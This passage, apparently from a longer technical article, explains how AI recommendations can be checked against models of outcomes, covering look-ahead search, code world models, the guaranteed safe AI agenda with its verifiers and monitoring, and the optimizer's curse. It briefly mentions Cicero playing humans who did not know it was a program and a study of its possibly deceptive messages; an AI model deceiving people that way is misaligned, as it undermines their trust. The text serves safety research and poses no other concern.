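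Tolmach and Klaus cite other results in which formal translations were well formed but often inaccurate. Lean could process 89.5% of one agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% of the translations kept the original meaning. When frontier models wrote formal descriptions of existing software systems, nearly all the descriptions were grammatically correct, but they scored only about 46% on whether they matched the code. When asked to describe the software Etcd, Claude essentially reproduced a published description of the general method Etcd uses, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's own code.

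Some of these errors are easy to catch automatically. A solver can test whether the premises of a claim can all be true together, which would have exposed the problem with 3ˣ = 5. Amazon's service does this before it considers the conclusion. Developers can also give a program and its formal description the same inputs and compare the results, if both can run. Anthropic's team did something similar after Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it matched a formal description of Python's behaviour. OpenNET reports that the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and the standard version of Python. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

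A written policy cannot run, so its translation can only be checked against what its writers meant. Test cases help if an expert knows the right verdict for each one. For the dosing policy, one test with a patient who takes the other medicine would have revealed the missing exception, but somebody had to think of that patient or recognise the case when the solver generated it.

Sometimes the original words are ambiguous. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers "may be entitled for a refund" if departure is at least five hours late, but it is unclear whether this includes people who waited and took the flight. If a translator turns "may be entitled" into "is entitled", a solver can prove that a passenger who flew six hours late is entitled to a refund. If the translator adds the condition that the passenger did not travel, the solver can prove the opposite. The solver makes no error in either case,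 and only the airline can settle which rule it meant.

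## Look-ahead search: testing a recommendation by its predicted consequences

Look-ahead search tests a recommended dose by predicting what it will do to the patient. It uses a model of outcomes to predict the results of the recommendation and of the alternatives, including what the doctor could do next in each case, and then compares them. A dose can pass checks that use rules, retrieved passages or proofs without any prediction of its effects.

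The *state* is everything the prediction depends on, such as the patient's eGFR and the amount of drug in the blood. An *action* is something the doctor could do, such as prescribing 400 mg a day for a week. The *transition* takes a state and an action and gives the next state. The *value* of a state is a number that measures how well things can go from there.

### A two-week decision

Suppose the doctor must choose between 1,000 mg and 400 mg a day for the patient with an eGFR of 25. In the second week the doctor can repeat the dose or pause the drug. Each week's score is symptom relief minus harm. All the numbers are invented.

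| Week 1 | Score | Week 2 | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | 8 | Repeat | −20 | −12 |
| 1,000 mg | 8 | Pause | −4 | 4 |
| 400 mg | 5 | Repeat | 5 | 10 |
| 400 mg | 5 | Pause | 0 | 5 |

After one week, 1,000 mg looks better. But the kidneys have removed little of the drug, so a second week at that dose is toxic, and even a pause leaves the patient with side effects. The search works backwards. It keeps the better action for the second week and adds its score to the first week's:

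value of 1,000 mg = 8 + max(−20, −4) = 4

value of 400 mg = 5 + max(5, 0) = 10

If an outcome is uncertain, the search averages over the possibilities. Suppose the drug builds up in a patient like this with probability p, and a blood test after the first week shows whether it has. If it has not, a second week at 1,000 mg scores 8 again. Then

value of 1,000 mg = 8 + p × (−4) + (1 − p) × 8 = 16 − 12p

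This is below 10 if p is above 0.5. A model that estimates p at 0.4 therefore favours the overdose, and one that estimates it at 0.6 favours the lower dose.

The length of the forecast also affects the ranking. If the harm appeared only in the third week, the two-week tree would give 1,000 mg a total of 16 and rank it first. A search that stops early needs an estimate of what happens afterward. But searching further ahead quickly increases the computation required. With ten possible doses each week, there are ten billion dose sequences over ten weeks.

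### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search copes with such numbers by spending most of its effort on the actions that have done well so far. It starts from the current state and repeats four steps, usually hundreds or thousands of times:

1. **Selection:** Follow the tree built so far, using a formula to pick an action at each state.
2. **Expansion:** On reaching a state with an untried action, try it and add the resulting state to the tree.
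3. **Simulation:** Estimate the value of the new state, often by taking random actions until the end and recording the final score.
4. **Backpropagation:** Use that score to update the average and the count for every action on the path.

The standard formula for the first step is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". In state s, it picks the action a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

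Here Q(s, a) is the average score of the simulations that took action a in state s. N(s) is the number of simulations that passed through s, N(s, a) is the number of those that took a, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried. It is usually √2 for scores between 0 and 1.

Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a state. Action A has an average score of 0.6 from 80 tries, and action B has 0.5 from 20. The formula gives A about 0.94 and B about 1.18, so the program next tries B, whose average is less certain. After the last simulation, the program typically recommends the action it has tried most often.

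The search takes place entirely inside the transition model. More simulations bring the choice closer to the best one under that model, but they cannot correct a wrong transition.

### Choosing, ranking and vetoing

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict the next state as text, such as the web page that follows a click. It distinguishes systems that choose actions based on these predictions from systems that use them to screen actions a language model has already proposed. Screening can mean ranking several proposals or blocking a single one.

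When search chooses the action, it can find options that nobody proposed. AlphaGo, which combined tree search with neural networks, did this in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move broke a convention that players learn as children, and some people thought the operator had made a mistake, according to an interview in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). AlphaGo won the game. A search limited to moves that experts suggested would probably never have examined that move.

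Search that ranks a language model's proposals can do no better than the best of them. Ranking is useful when real tests are slow or expensive. Li and colleagues describe a system that predicts test reports for several proposed software fixes and selects the most promising fix before running the real tests. However, a candidate may rank first because of a prediction error, and this becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows.

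A verifier can veto an action by predicting the outcome of that action alone. It predicts that 1,000 mg a day will lead to a toxic level in the blood, so it rejects that dose. It would accept a dose too weak to help, unless the specification also required a benefit. If the predicted outcome of every candidate looks doubtful, a system called WAC returns the candidates to the language model with the reasons, so that it can try again. On a set of web tasks, this consistently worked better than only ranking the candidates.

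Look-ahead search needs the most accurate transition model when it chooses the action itself. A veto can work if the model correctly predicts the consequences of the proposed action, but a search over all actions may choose any action that the model overrates.

In each case, a program should run the check automatically, because a language model may not run it when given the choice. Li and colleagues cite research in which some language model agents had access to a world model but used it in fewer than 1% of episodes.

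### Where the transition model comes from

People can write the transition model by hand, as they do for the plan validator VAL and for the household robot checker. A pharmacologist could write one using equations for how fast the kidneys remove a drug. Such a model runs quickly and an expert can inspect it, but every new subject needs someone who knows it well enough to write the rules.

A language model can also write the program. It reads the rules once and turns them into code, which then runs without the model. The code gives the same answer every time, and people can read and test it.

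The third option is to have a language model predict the next state from the current state and the action. This needs no written rules, so it works for situations that can't be captured in code, such as a customer's reaction to an offer. Li and colleagues recommend code where the rules are fixed and precise, and language models where the outcome depends on broad knowledge of the world. Training on recorded examples improves the predictions. In two text environments with a clear structure, trained models predicted about 99% of single steps correctly, but they did much worse on a simulated shopping site.

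In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a program written by a language model ran at 14,997 steps per second on a laptop, while a language model that predicted each state ran at 0.32. At those speeds, a search with 1,000 simulations of ten steps each would take the program less than a second and the language model almost nine hours.

Programs written by language models can become less accurate as the number of interacting rules they must represent grows. Schwoebel and colleagues had a small model, with seven billion parameters, write programs to predict what would happen in invented worlds. The programs predicted 100% of test cases correctly with four rules, 53% with eight and 15% with 16. Larger models may be able to write accurate programs for worlds with more rules.

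"Verified" in the paper's title means that a program ran without breaking declared conditions and, in some versions, that a second language model approved it. These checks do not establish that the rules are right. When an even smaller model wrote the programs, the checks accepted all of them, although none was correct in every case.

### Code world models in ten games

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues tested whether a language model plays better by choosing moves itself or by writing a program that a search algorithm uses to choose them. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, the written rules of a game and records of five matches played with random moves. The model wrote a Python program with functions that list the legal moves, apply a move, detect the end of the game and give the final score.

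Software turned every recorded move into a test. If the program predicted a next state that differed from the record, the error message went back to the language model for another attempt. This continued until all the tests passed or the budget ran out. Monte Carlo tree search then used the program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations for each.

The ten games were:

- **Nothing hidden:** tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, backgammon, and new variants of tic-tac-toe and chess.
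- **Some information hidden:** Leduc poker, bargaining, gin rummy, and two new games called Quadranto and Hand of War.

Lehrach and colleagues invented four of the games for the study, so Gemini could not have learned them in training. For games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards, the language model also wrote a function to estimate that information from what the player has seen.

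Search through the generated programs beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five games without hidden information, where it was about as strong as the same search using the game's real code. It matched or beat Gemini in four of the five games with hidden information, the exception being Hand of War. Gemini also wrote the programs, so the gain did not come from a stronger language model.

The success in gin rummy, one of the nine, is weak evidence for the method. The game has a complicated scoring procedure, and the program still got more than a fifth of test transitions wrong after 500 calls to the language model. It did well only because Gemini played very badly.

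Passing every test does not guarantee that a program is good enough for search. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) added a rule to the small chess variant: if the game reaches 100 moves with both generals alive, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decides about 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players.

If a rule affects a share r of random games, the chance that it affects none of N such games is (1 − r)ᴺ. For this rule, that chance is 36% with 40 games and 88% with five. A program that lacks the rule can therefore match every recorded move. A version without the rule scored 40.4% against an opponent whose program included it, compared with 49.5% when both sides had it.

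Aguilar Martín then had GPT-5.4-mini write 20 programs from a description that left out the rule. Nine passed the test on random games, but all nine played worse than a correct program. More examples did not help, because the language model translated the rules it was given and did not infer the missing one. With the complete description, all 20 programs passed and played almost as well as the real code.

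Random play rarely reaches the situations that good players aim for, so tests based on it can miss the rules that matter most. Outside games, there may be no complete set of rules to translate.

### When looking ahead does harm

A poor transition model can be worse than none. Schwoebel and colleagues tested this in a small simulation of a software team that had to divide its time between shipping work, fixing bugs and tidying old code. The score after 12 steps was the work shipped, minus the bugs, minus half the "debt" of untidy code. Each planner predicted outcomes with its own transition model, but its actions took effect in the true simulation.

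| How the planner chose actions | Steps ahead | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Search through the checked program | 3 | 7.5 |
| Search through the true rules | 3 | 7.5 |
| Simple heuristic without predictions | none | 5.0 |
| Random actions, average of five runs | none | 3.8 |
| Search through a language model's predictions | 2 | 0.0 |

The checked program was as good as the true rules. The language model's predictions led the planner to do worse than random actions.

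This small experiment used one invented world, one 12-step task and a language model with only seven billion parameters. The comparison is also uneven. The language model made predictions so slowly that its search looked only two steps ahead, and it still took 86 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the program. Separating the effect of bad predictions from that of a shorter search would require a two-step search with the program. When the software could not read the language model's reply, it assumed that the action had changed nothing, so the score of 0.0 reflects unreadable replies as well as wrong predictions.

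A related test suggests that other kinds of models can have the same problem. Schwoebel and colleagues trained simple statistical models on 10,000 observed transitions and ran the search on their predictions. The search scored −2.6 with a small neural network and −7.4 with a linear model. It had reached states unlike those in the training data, where the models' predictions were unreliable.

### How errors add up over several steps

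A language model that predicts one step at a time starts each prediction from the previous one. If it underestimates how much of a drug is left in the blood after the first week, its forecast for the second week starts from a level that is too low.

Let e be the probability of an error at each step, and suppose that errors at different steps are independent. A prediction of t steps is exact only if every step is right, which has probability

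(1 − e) × (1 − e) × … × (1 − e) = (1 − e)ᵗ

| Error rate per step | Exact after 10 steps | Exact after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% |

For 90% of 20-step predictions to be exact, the error rate per step must be about 0.5%.

Real errors are not independent, so the formula is only a guide. One mistake can take the model into an unfamiliar state and make further mistakes more likely. Many errors, though, have no effect on the decision. A slightly wrong forecast of the drug level doesn't matter as long as 400 mg still ranks first. But the size of an error is a poor guide to its importance. For example, Li and colleagues describe predicted web pages that closely resemble the real page but lack the one product the user wants to buy.

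Measurements show the same decline. Schwoebel and colleagues compared 20-step predictions by programs and a language model for eight action sequences in each of three simulated worlds. The programs predicted all 24 sequences exactly, while the language model made at least one error in every sequence. Its first error came on average at step 1.4 in one world, 2.0 in another and 11.2 in the third. For agents that operate a computer, Li and colleagues report that predictions supported by retrieved tutorials were useful for up to three steps and then deteriorated.

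A program does not accumulate random errors in this way. If its rules are right, its forecast is as exact for step 20 as for step 1. If a rule is wrong, the program makes the same mistake every time the rule applies, which makes the mistake easier to find and correct.

Planners can also limit the effect of prediction errors by carrying out only the first action, observing the real result and searching again from there. A doctor does this by prescribing one week of a drug and then ordering a blood test. Errors then build up only within each search, not over the whole treatment. This does not help if the first action does lasting harm.

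### Cicero

Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, was one of the best-known early systems to combine a language model with this kind of planning. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes the system. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private before each turn, then all move at once, and nobody has to keep a promise.

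In Cicero, a language model wrote the messages and a planner chose the moves, based on its predictions of what the other players would do. The planner then gave the language model an "intent", meaning the moves planned for Cicero and those expected from the player receiving the message. Experts judged 93% of the resulting messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the intent nor the board.

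To predict player i, the planner looked for the strategy πᵢ that maximises

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ, τᵢ)

The first term is player i's expected value when the others play π₋ᵢ. The strategy τᵢ is what a model trained on human games predicts from the board and the conversation, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far πᵢ departs from it. The larger λ is, the more the prediction follows human habits and the conversation rather than self-interest. A promise therefore affected Cicero's forecast, but Cicero could still predict that the player would break it.

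In one example, Cicero played France and offered England a truce, and its next moves depended on England's reply. When England agreed, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would retreat and began to move its own armies away. When England replied with hostility, Cicero estimated about a 90% chance of an attack and kept its defences in place. When England offered to retreat if Cicero left two territories empty, Cicero kept its armies where they were.

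Several filters then checked each message before it was sent:

- **Nonsense:** A set of 16 classifiers looked for typical language model mistakes. The filter caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a test on 362 examples.
- **Contradiction:** Another filter removed messages that made the planned moves less likely. It caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan, and blocked 24% of all messages.
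- **Consequences:** The planner predicted how the other players would act after each candidate message, and discarded messages that would make Cicero's planned move less valuable. An example is a message that reveals an attack to its victim. Experts preferred the accepted messages to the rejected ones 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

The last filter is a look-ahead veto, and its modest result shows how hard it is to predict how people will react to a message. The planner also considered only a message's effect on the current turn. It relied on a learned estimate of value for everything after that, and ignored how the message would affect trust later in the game.

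Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know they were playing a program. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. It still sent some messages that contradicted its plans or misdescribed the board. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that players overlooked them because negotiations lasted only five minutes and people make similar mistakes.

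These results do not show how much Cicero's messages contributed to its success. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) points out that the success could have come from Cicero's strategy instead of its language. It studies the question in new games where people marked the messages they thought were deceptive.

Later language models can play Diplomacy without a specialised planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that describes the board in text, so that ordinary language models can negotiate and choose moves without extra training. A model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish games, and larger models played best. Finishing a game is a much lower standard than doubling the average score of human opponents. A language model that chooses its own moves also has no separate forecast to check them against.

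## Why a reliable model of outcomes is needed

Look-ahead search depends on a model of outcomes, and so does any other check that is meant to rule out harm. The argument has four steps:

1. Harm is a fact about outcomes.
2. The input and the output, here the patient's record and the recommended dose, do not by themselves imply anything about outcomes.
3. To certify that a recommendation is harmless, a verifier therefore needs a further premise that links the two to what happens next. That premise is a model of outcomes.
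4. The certificate holds only as far as the model does.

The second step can look wrong because the linking premise is often unstated. An eGFR of 25 and a dose of 400 mg imply nothing about next week's blood test without the premise that this dose keeps the drug at a safe level in such patients. The label's limit depends on that premise but doesn't state it.

A good track record can sometimes replace an explicit model. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably low (with 95% confidence, below about three per million miles). Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this inference assumes that future roads will resemble past ones. Human drivers might become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them, which would make the earlier miles poor evidence of future safety. Relying on a track record therefore also requires an assumption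 about the world, though it can be left unstated.

Bridges are an example of how an explicit theory can help reduce failures. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspection presumably helped too.

### Guaranteed safe AI

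Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 that includes Steve Omohundro and Nora Ammann, turned this argument into a research agenda called guaranteed safe AI. It combines three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. This is the model of outcomes.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model. If the model has no variable for kidney damage, the specification cannot forbid kidney damage.
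- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, for the system's output under that model.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety they would give if they worked. The table shows some of the levels.

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none<br>1: a black-box simulator learned from data | 2: learned causal models, tested against scientists' own<br>3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be faithful simplifications of physics<br>5: none needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
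| Specification (0–7) | 0: none<br>1: human judges' intuitions<br>2: ordinary language that an AI interprets | 3: hand-written conditions for limited properties<br>5: parts that an AI wrote and people audited | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no measured assurance<br>1: improvised tests | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure<br>10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

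They consider a verifier of level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. One system can mix levels, for example by modelling its own sensors rigorously and the people around it less so. But a level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator may not hold in the real world, because the simulator is a black box that may be wrong.

The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Where possible, it should also predict too many bad outcomes rather than too few. A verifier that uses such a cautious, inexact model can still be sound, but it will reject some good recommendations.

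### A correct calculation with last year's kidneys

A one-line model of outcomes is enough to test the 1,000 mg recommendation. When someone takes a drug regularly, its level in the blood settles around an average:

average concentration = dose rate ÷ clearance

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. Suppose that the drug becomes toxic above 20 mg/L, and that the patient's clearance has fallen from 5 litres an hour last year to 1.25 now. A dose of 1,000 mg a day is 41.7 mg an hour, so the model gives these averages:

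| Daily dose | With last year's clearance (5 L/h) | With the current clearance (1.25 L/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | 8.3 mg/L | 33.3 mg/L |
| 400 mg | 3.3 mg/L | 13.3 mg/L |

A verifier that uses last year's clearance from the record predicts a concentration of 8.3 mg/L, below the toxic limit of 20 mg/L, and approves 1,000 mg. The equation and arithmetic are correct, and a proof assistant would accept the proof, but the patient's concentration reaches 33.3 mg/L. A simple rule check using this week's eGFR would have caught the overdose, so a detailed outcome check can be worse than a crude rule if its data are out of date.

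The model doesn't always have to be exact. At 1,000 mg a day, the average concentration exceeds 20 mg/L when clearance falls below 2.08 L/h, so any clearance estimate below that figure leads to the correct rejection. If the true clearance is near that threshold, a small error could change the decision.

The specification also limits what the check can establish, because it covers only the average concentration. If a patient takes all 400 mg at once, the concentration will be above 13.3 mg/L for part of the day. If brief peaks are dangerous, the verifier needs a condition on peaks and a more detailed model to test that condition.

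### What makes a model reliable

A model has to be accurate about the proposed action, which may differ from the actions in its data. Doctors seldom give 1,000 mg to a patient with an eGFR of 25, so hospital records contain little evidence about the dose that the verifier needs to judge. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in self-driving cars. Records of competent driving rarely show what follows a serious mistake, so a model trained on them is unreliable at predicting what happens when a car brakes late or pulls out too early.

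To fix this, they caused mistakes in a simulator by using partly trained driving programs and deliberate disturbances. An expert program labelled every situation with the action it would have taken. A planner using the resulting model completed 95% of its routes on average in the CARLA driving simulator, more than the methods they compared it with. However, the simulator gave the planner an exact overhead view, which a real car lacks.

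Researchers cannot deliberately give patients overdoses to collect data. An equation based on how the kidneys work is useful because it also applies to doses that doctors have not tried, but it can still fail outside the tested range. For example, the body removes some drugs more slowly once their level is high, so assuming a fixed clearance would make a large dose of those drugs look safer than it is.

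The model also has to be causal, meaning that it predicts what will happen if someone changes the action. A model can predict well without doing this. Take these invented hospital records, in which doctors mostly gave the high dose to patients with good kidneys:

| Kidney function | Patients on the high dose | Harmed | Patients on the low dose | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 900 | 36 (4%) | 100 | 2 (2%) |
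| Poor | 100 | 40 (40%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 76 (7.6%) | 1,000 | 92 (9.2%) |

The high dose harms a larger share of patients in each group but a smaller share overall. A model that ignores kidney function would correctly predict that patients on the high dose are harmed less often. If a doctor therefore moved a patient with poor kidneys to the high dose, that patient's risk of harm would rise from 10% to 40%. Kidney function is a *confounder* because it affects both the doctor's choice of dose and the outcome.

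Qu and colleagues faced a similar problem in driving. Hard braking and danger tend to occur together in the data, so a model can learn that braking makes a collision more likely. During training, they therefore compared each recorded sequence of actions with a copy that had extra braking, and penalised the model whenever it rated the copy as riskier. This adds the causal assumption that extra braking does not increase risk, which could not be learned from the data. The assumption is usually right, but hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

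A reliable model must also provide a measure of its uncertainty. Suppose the laboratory can determine only that the patient's clearance is between 0.9 and 1.7 L/h. A dose of 400 mg then gives an average between 9.8 and 18.5 mg/L, which is safe across the whole range. A dose of 500 mg gives a safe average of 16.7 mg/L at the best clearance estimate of 1.25 L/h, but an unsafe 23.1 mg/L at 0.9 L/h. A verifier that checks only the best estimate would therefore accept a dose that it would reject if it checked the whole range.

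Uncertainty about what people will do is hard to express as a range or a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can list every action a person might take, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier should test each one. If the patient might misread the instructions and take double the dose every day, 400 mg becomes 800 mg and the average rises to 26.7 mg/L. No dose above 300 mg would then pass. Each added possibility strengthens the guarantee but leaves fewer recommendations that can satisfy it.

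Finally, the inputs have to be current, and someone has to check that the predictions still match events. If the model predicted 8.3 mg/L and a blood test a few days later shows 22 mg/L, the approval should lapse. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this kind of monitoring for AI systems in use, together with a trusted backup, because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't simply be switched off. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal.

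### How much harm a small error can do

The *simulation lemma* limits how far a model's errors can distort the value of a plan. It is a standard result in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act from rewards. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it with these conventions:

- Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1.
- A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ is a number below 1. The total value of a plan is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ).
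- The model's expected reward is wrong by at most ε_R in any state.
- For every state and action, the absolute errors in the probabilities of the possible next states add up to at most ε_T. If the model moves 1% of the probability from the right state to a wrong one, this sum is 0.02.

Let V be the true value of a plan and V̂ the value that the model predicts for it. The original lemma says that

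|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

The second term has (1 − γ)² in the denominator, so errors about what happens next matter much more over long horizons than errors about rewards. This limit can exceed the largest value that any plan could have, because it counts the same misplaced probability again at later steps. Lobel and Parr track how much of the predicted probability still overlaps with the truth after each step, and obtain

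|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

No smaller limit is possible under the same conditions. In the worst case, a patient stays well forever in one version of the world, but in the other has a small chance at each step of entering a state with no further reward.

A planner that picks the plan the model rates highest can lose up to twice this amount, because the model may underrate the best plan and overrate the chosen one. The table gives the limits for a model that has perfect rewards but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step.

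| γ | Largest possible value | Original limit on the error | Tight limit | Most the chosen plan can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |

With γ at 0.9, which gives weight to roughly the next ten steps, the 1% error can cause a loss of about a sixth of the largest possible value. At 0.99, almost all of it can be lost. Typical losses are smaller, but a guarantee has to allow for the worst case. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from how people train the model, because better mathematics cannot tighten the dependence on the horizon.

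The lemma also requires the limit on errors to hold for every state and action, including ones that nobody has tried. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version that measures the model's error on the data collected. It adds a term that grows as the plan departs from the behaviour that produced the data. This term would be large for 1,000 mg at an eGFR of 25, however well the model fits the hospital's records.

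### The optimizer's curse

Choosing among recommendations adds a bias of its own. Suppose ten treatments are in fact equally good, and the model's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The treatment with the highest prediction is then the one with the most flattering error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overstatement as the standard deviation of the errors times the expected maximum of N standard normal numbers:

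| Options compared | Average overstatement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 2 points on a health score, the treatment predicted to be the best of ten looks about 3 points better than it is, even though each prediction is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

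Qu and colleagues prove a general version that doesn't need equally good options or normal errors. Write each prediction as the true value plus an error. The chosen option has the highest prediction, so

error(chosen) + true(chosen) ≥ error(best) + true(best)

Moving the terms around gives

error(chosen) − error(best) ≥ true(best) − true(chosen) ≥ 0

The truly best option is fixed in advance, so its error averages zero. The chosen option's error must therefore average at least the value lost by choosing it.

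The overstatement shrinks when the options really differ. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) confirms this with revised simulations. According to *Decision System Engineering*, if a share λ of the variation in scores reflects true quality, the overstatement is √(1 − λ) times the figure in the table. When λ is one half, the highest-scoring of ten options is overrated by about 1.1 standard deviations instead of 1.5.

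The curse also makes a search less likely to select options that people understand well. In an example from *Decision System Engineering*, ten bidders compete for an item worth the same to all of them, and one knows its exact value. That bidder wins only if all nine others guess too low, which happens about once in 500 contests. By the same arithmetic, a search over ten equally good treatments would almost never select the one whose effects are known exactly.

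Good accuracy on past data does not prevent any of this, according to *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), because the search can still find the places where the model errs. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) identifies the same problem in language model agents that repeatedly edit a program or prompt and keep the version with the highest test score. In its method, the agent predicts the effect of each edit before the test and corrects its beliefs afterwards, which should help separate real improvements from lucky scores.

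The standard correction moves each score towards the average, and moves uncertain scores further. Suppose treatments average 50 points. Treatment A scores 60, but only half the variation in scores like A's reflects true quality, so its expected value is 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. Treatment B scores 57 from much better evidence, and 90% of the variation in scores like B's reflects true quality. Its expected value is 50 + 0.9 × 7 = 56.3, so B should rank first. The correction requires knowing how unreliable each score is, which is another reason for a model to state its uncertainty.

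### Power grids, treatments and wars

In a power grid, physical laws determine how electricity flows. Suppose line A carries 200 MW to a town, line B carries 100 MW, and a language model recommends switching off line A for repairs. All 300 MW would then flow through line B. If line B can carry only 250 MW, a verifier can reject the plan before anyone carries it out. Engineers measure the flows every few seconds, so the verifier's inputs are current. Demand, weather and equipment faults remain uncertain, but a verifier can test the plan against a range of possibilities for each.

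Proofs can be hard even when the equations are known. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), a plan for a British research programme, lists grid balancing among its possible uses but warns that directly proving that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be infeasible. One alternative is to find a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns a number to every state of the grid, like the height of a ball in a bowl. The number must fall whenever the grid is away from its normal state. Finding such a function is hard, but an AI system can do it, and a small trusted program can check the result.

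For treatments, people have good models of some parts of the body and poor models of others. The concentration equation predicts how much of a drug is in the blood, but not whether the drug will cure a particular patient or how it will affect someone with three other diseases. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Their example of a medical agent would need a model of the human body and the patient's surroundings, which is far more than anyone has.

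Patient records can fill some of the gaps if doctors recorded the confounders. One method, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to patients who received a dose that was unusual for people like them. In the invented records above, only one in ten patients with poor kidneys received the high dose, so each of those 100 patients counts ten times. The weighted risk of harm is 22% on the high dose and 6% on the low dose, which reverses the misleading totals. This correction would have been impossible if nobody had recorded kidney function. *Beating the Winner's Curse* combines such estimates with a safeguard against the optimizer's curse. It searches for treatment policies that score well and are likely to pass a later statistical test of whether they improve on current practice.

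War and diplomacy have no validated model of outcomes. If a language model recommends an ultimatum, whether the ultimatum prevents a war depends on what the other government believes, what it is hiding and how it expects others to react. There are few comparable cases, nobody can rerun them, and the other side may change its behaviour if it learns how the prediction works. Even a statistical model that can forecast where fighting is likely might be useless for comparing an ultimatum with an offer of talks.

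Cicero's planner had an easier problem than predicting a real government's reactions, because Diplomacy has fixed rules and many recorded games. Even so, its predictions of how players would react to a message were only modestly useful. A verifier that allowed for everything a real government might do would probably reject every recommendation. A verifier can still check whether a draft message breaks a treaty, misquotes an earlier agreement or exceeds the sender's authority, but these checks can't establish that sending the message is wise.

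Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness in fields where causes are uncertain, such as epidemiology and macroeconomics. A consistency check can show that a forecast contradicts its own assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true.

### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

In 2024 Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, argued that proofs apply to symbols and that strong proofs about the physical world won't be achievable in the near future. He gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that certain internal bugs would not make its landing software fail, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. Dickson says that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

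Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the models needed to guard against the most serious threats. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had proposed DNA synthesis machines that would not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A full-body simulation would also need detailed measurements of a particular body as its starting point. Even with a valid proof, a buyer would have to establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden defects or changes.

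Omohundro replied that known physics covers everything that happens under ordinary conditions on Earth, and that each branch of engineering has tested models of its own subject. A proof does not require simulating every detail. For example, one can prove that the total energy of a weight on an ideal spring stays constant, and so bound how far the weight will ever move, without calculating its path.

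His main point is that nobody has to verify an arbitrary system if engineers design systems to be verifiable. For DNA synthesis, he proposes a machine that makes only sequences with a digital signature from an approved body, and that erases its keys if anyone tampers with it. The proof would have to cover the signature check and the key erasure, while experts judge the biology. Dickson's objection about simulating human bodies does not apply to this narrower proposal, but his question about whether the real machine matches the proof still does.

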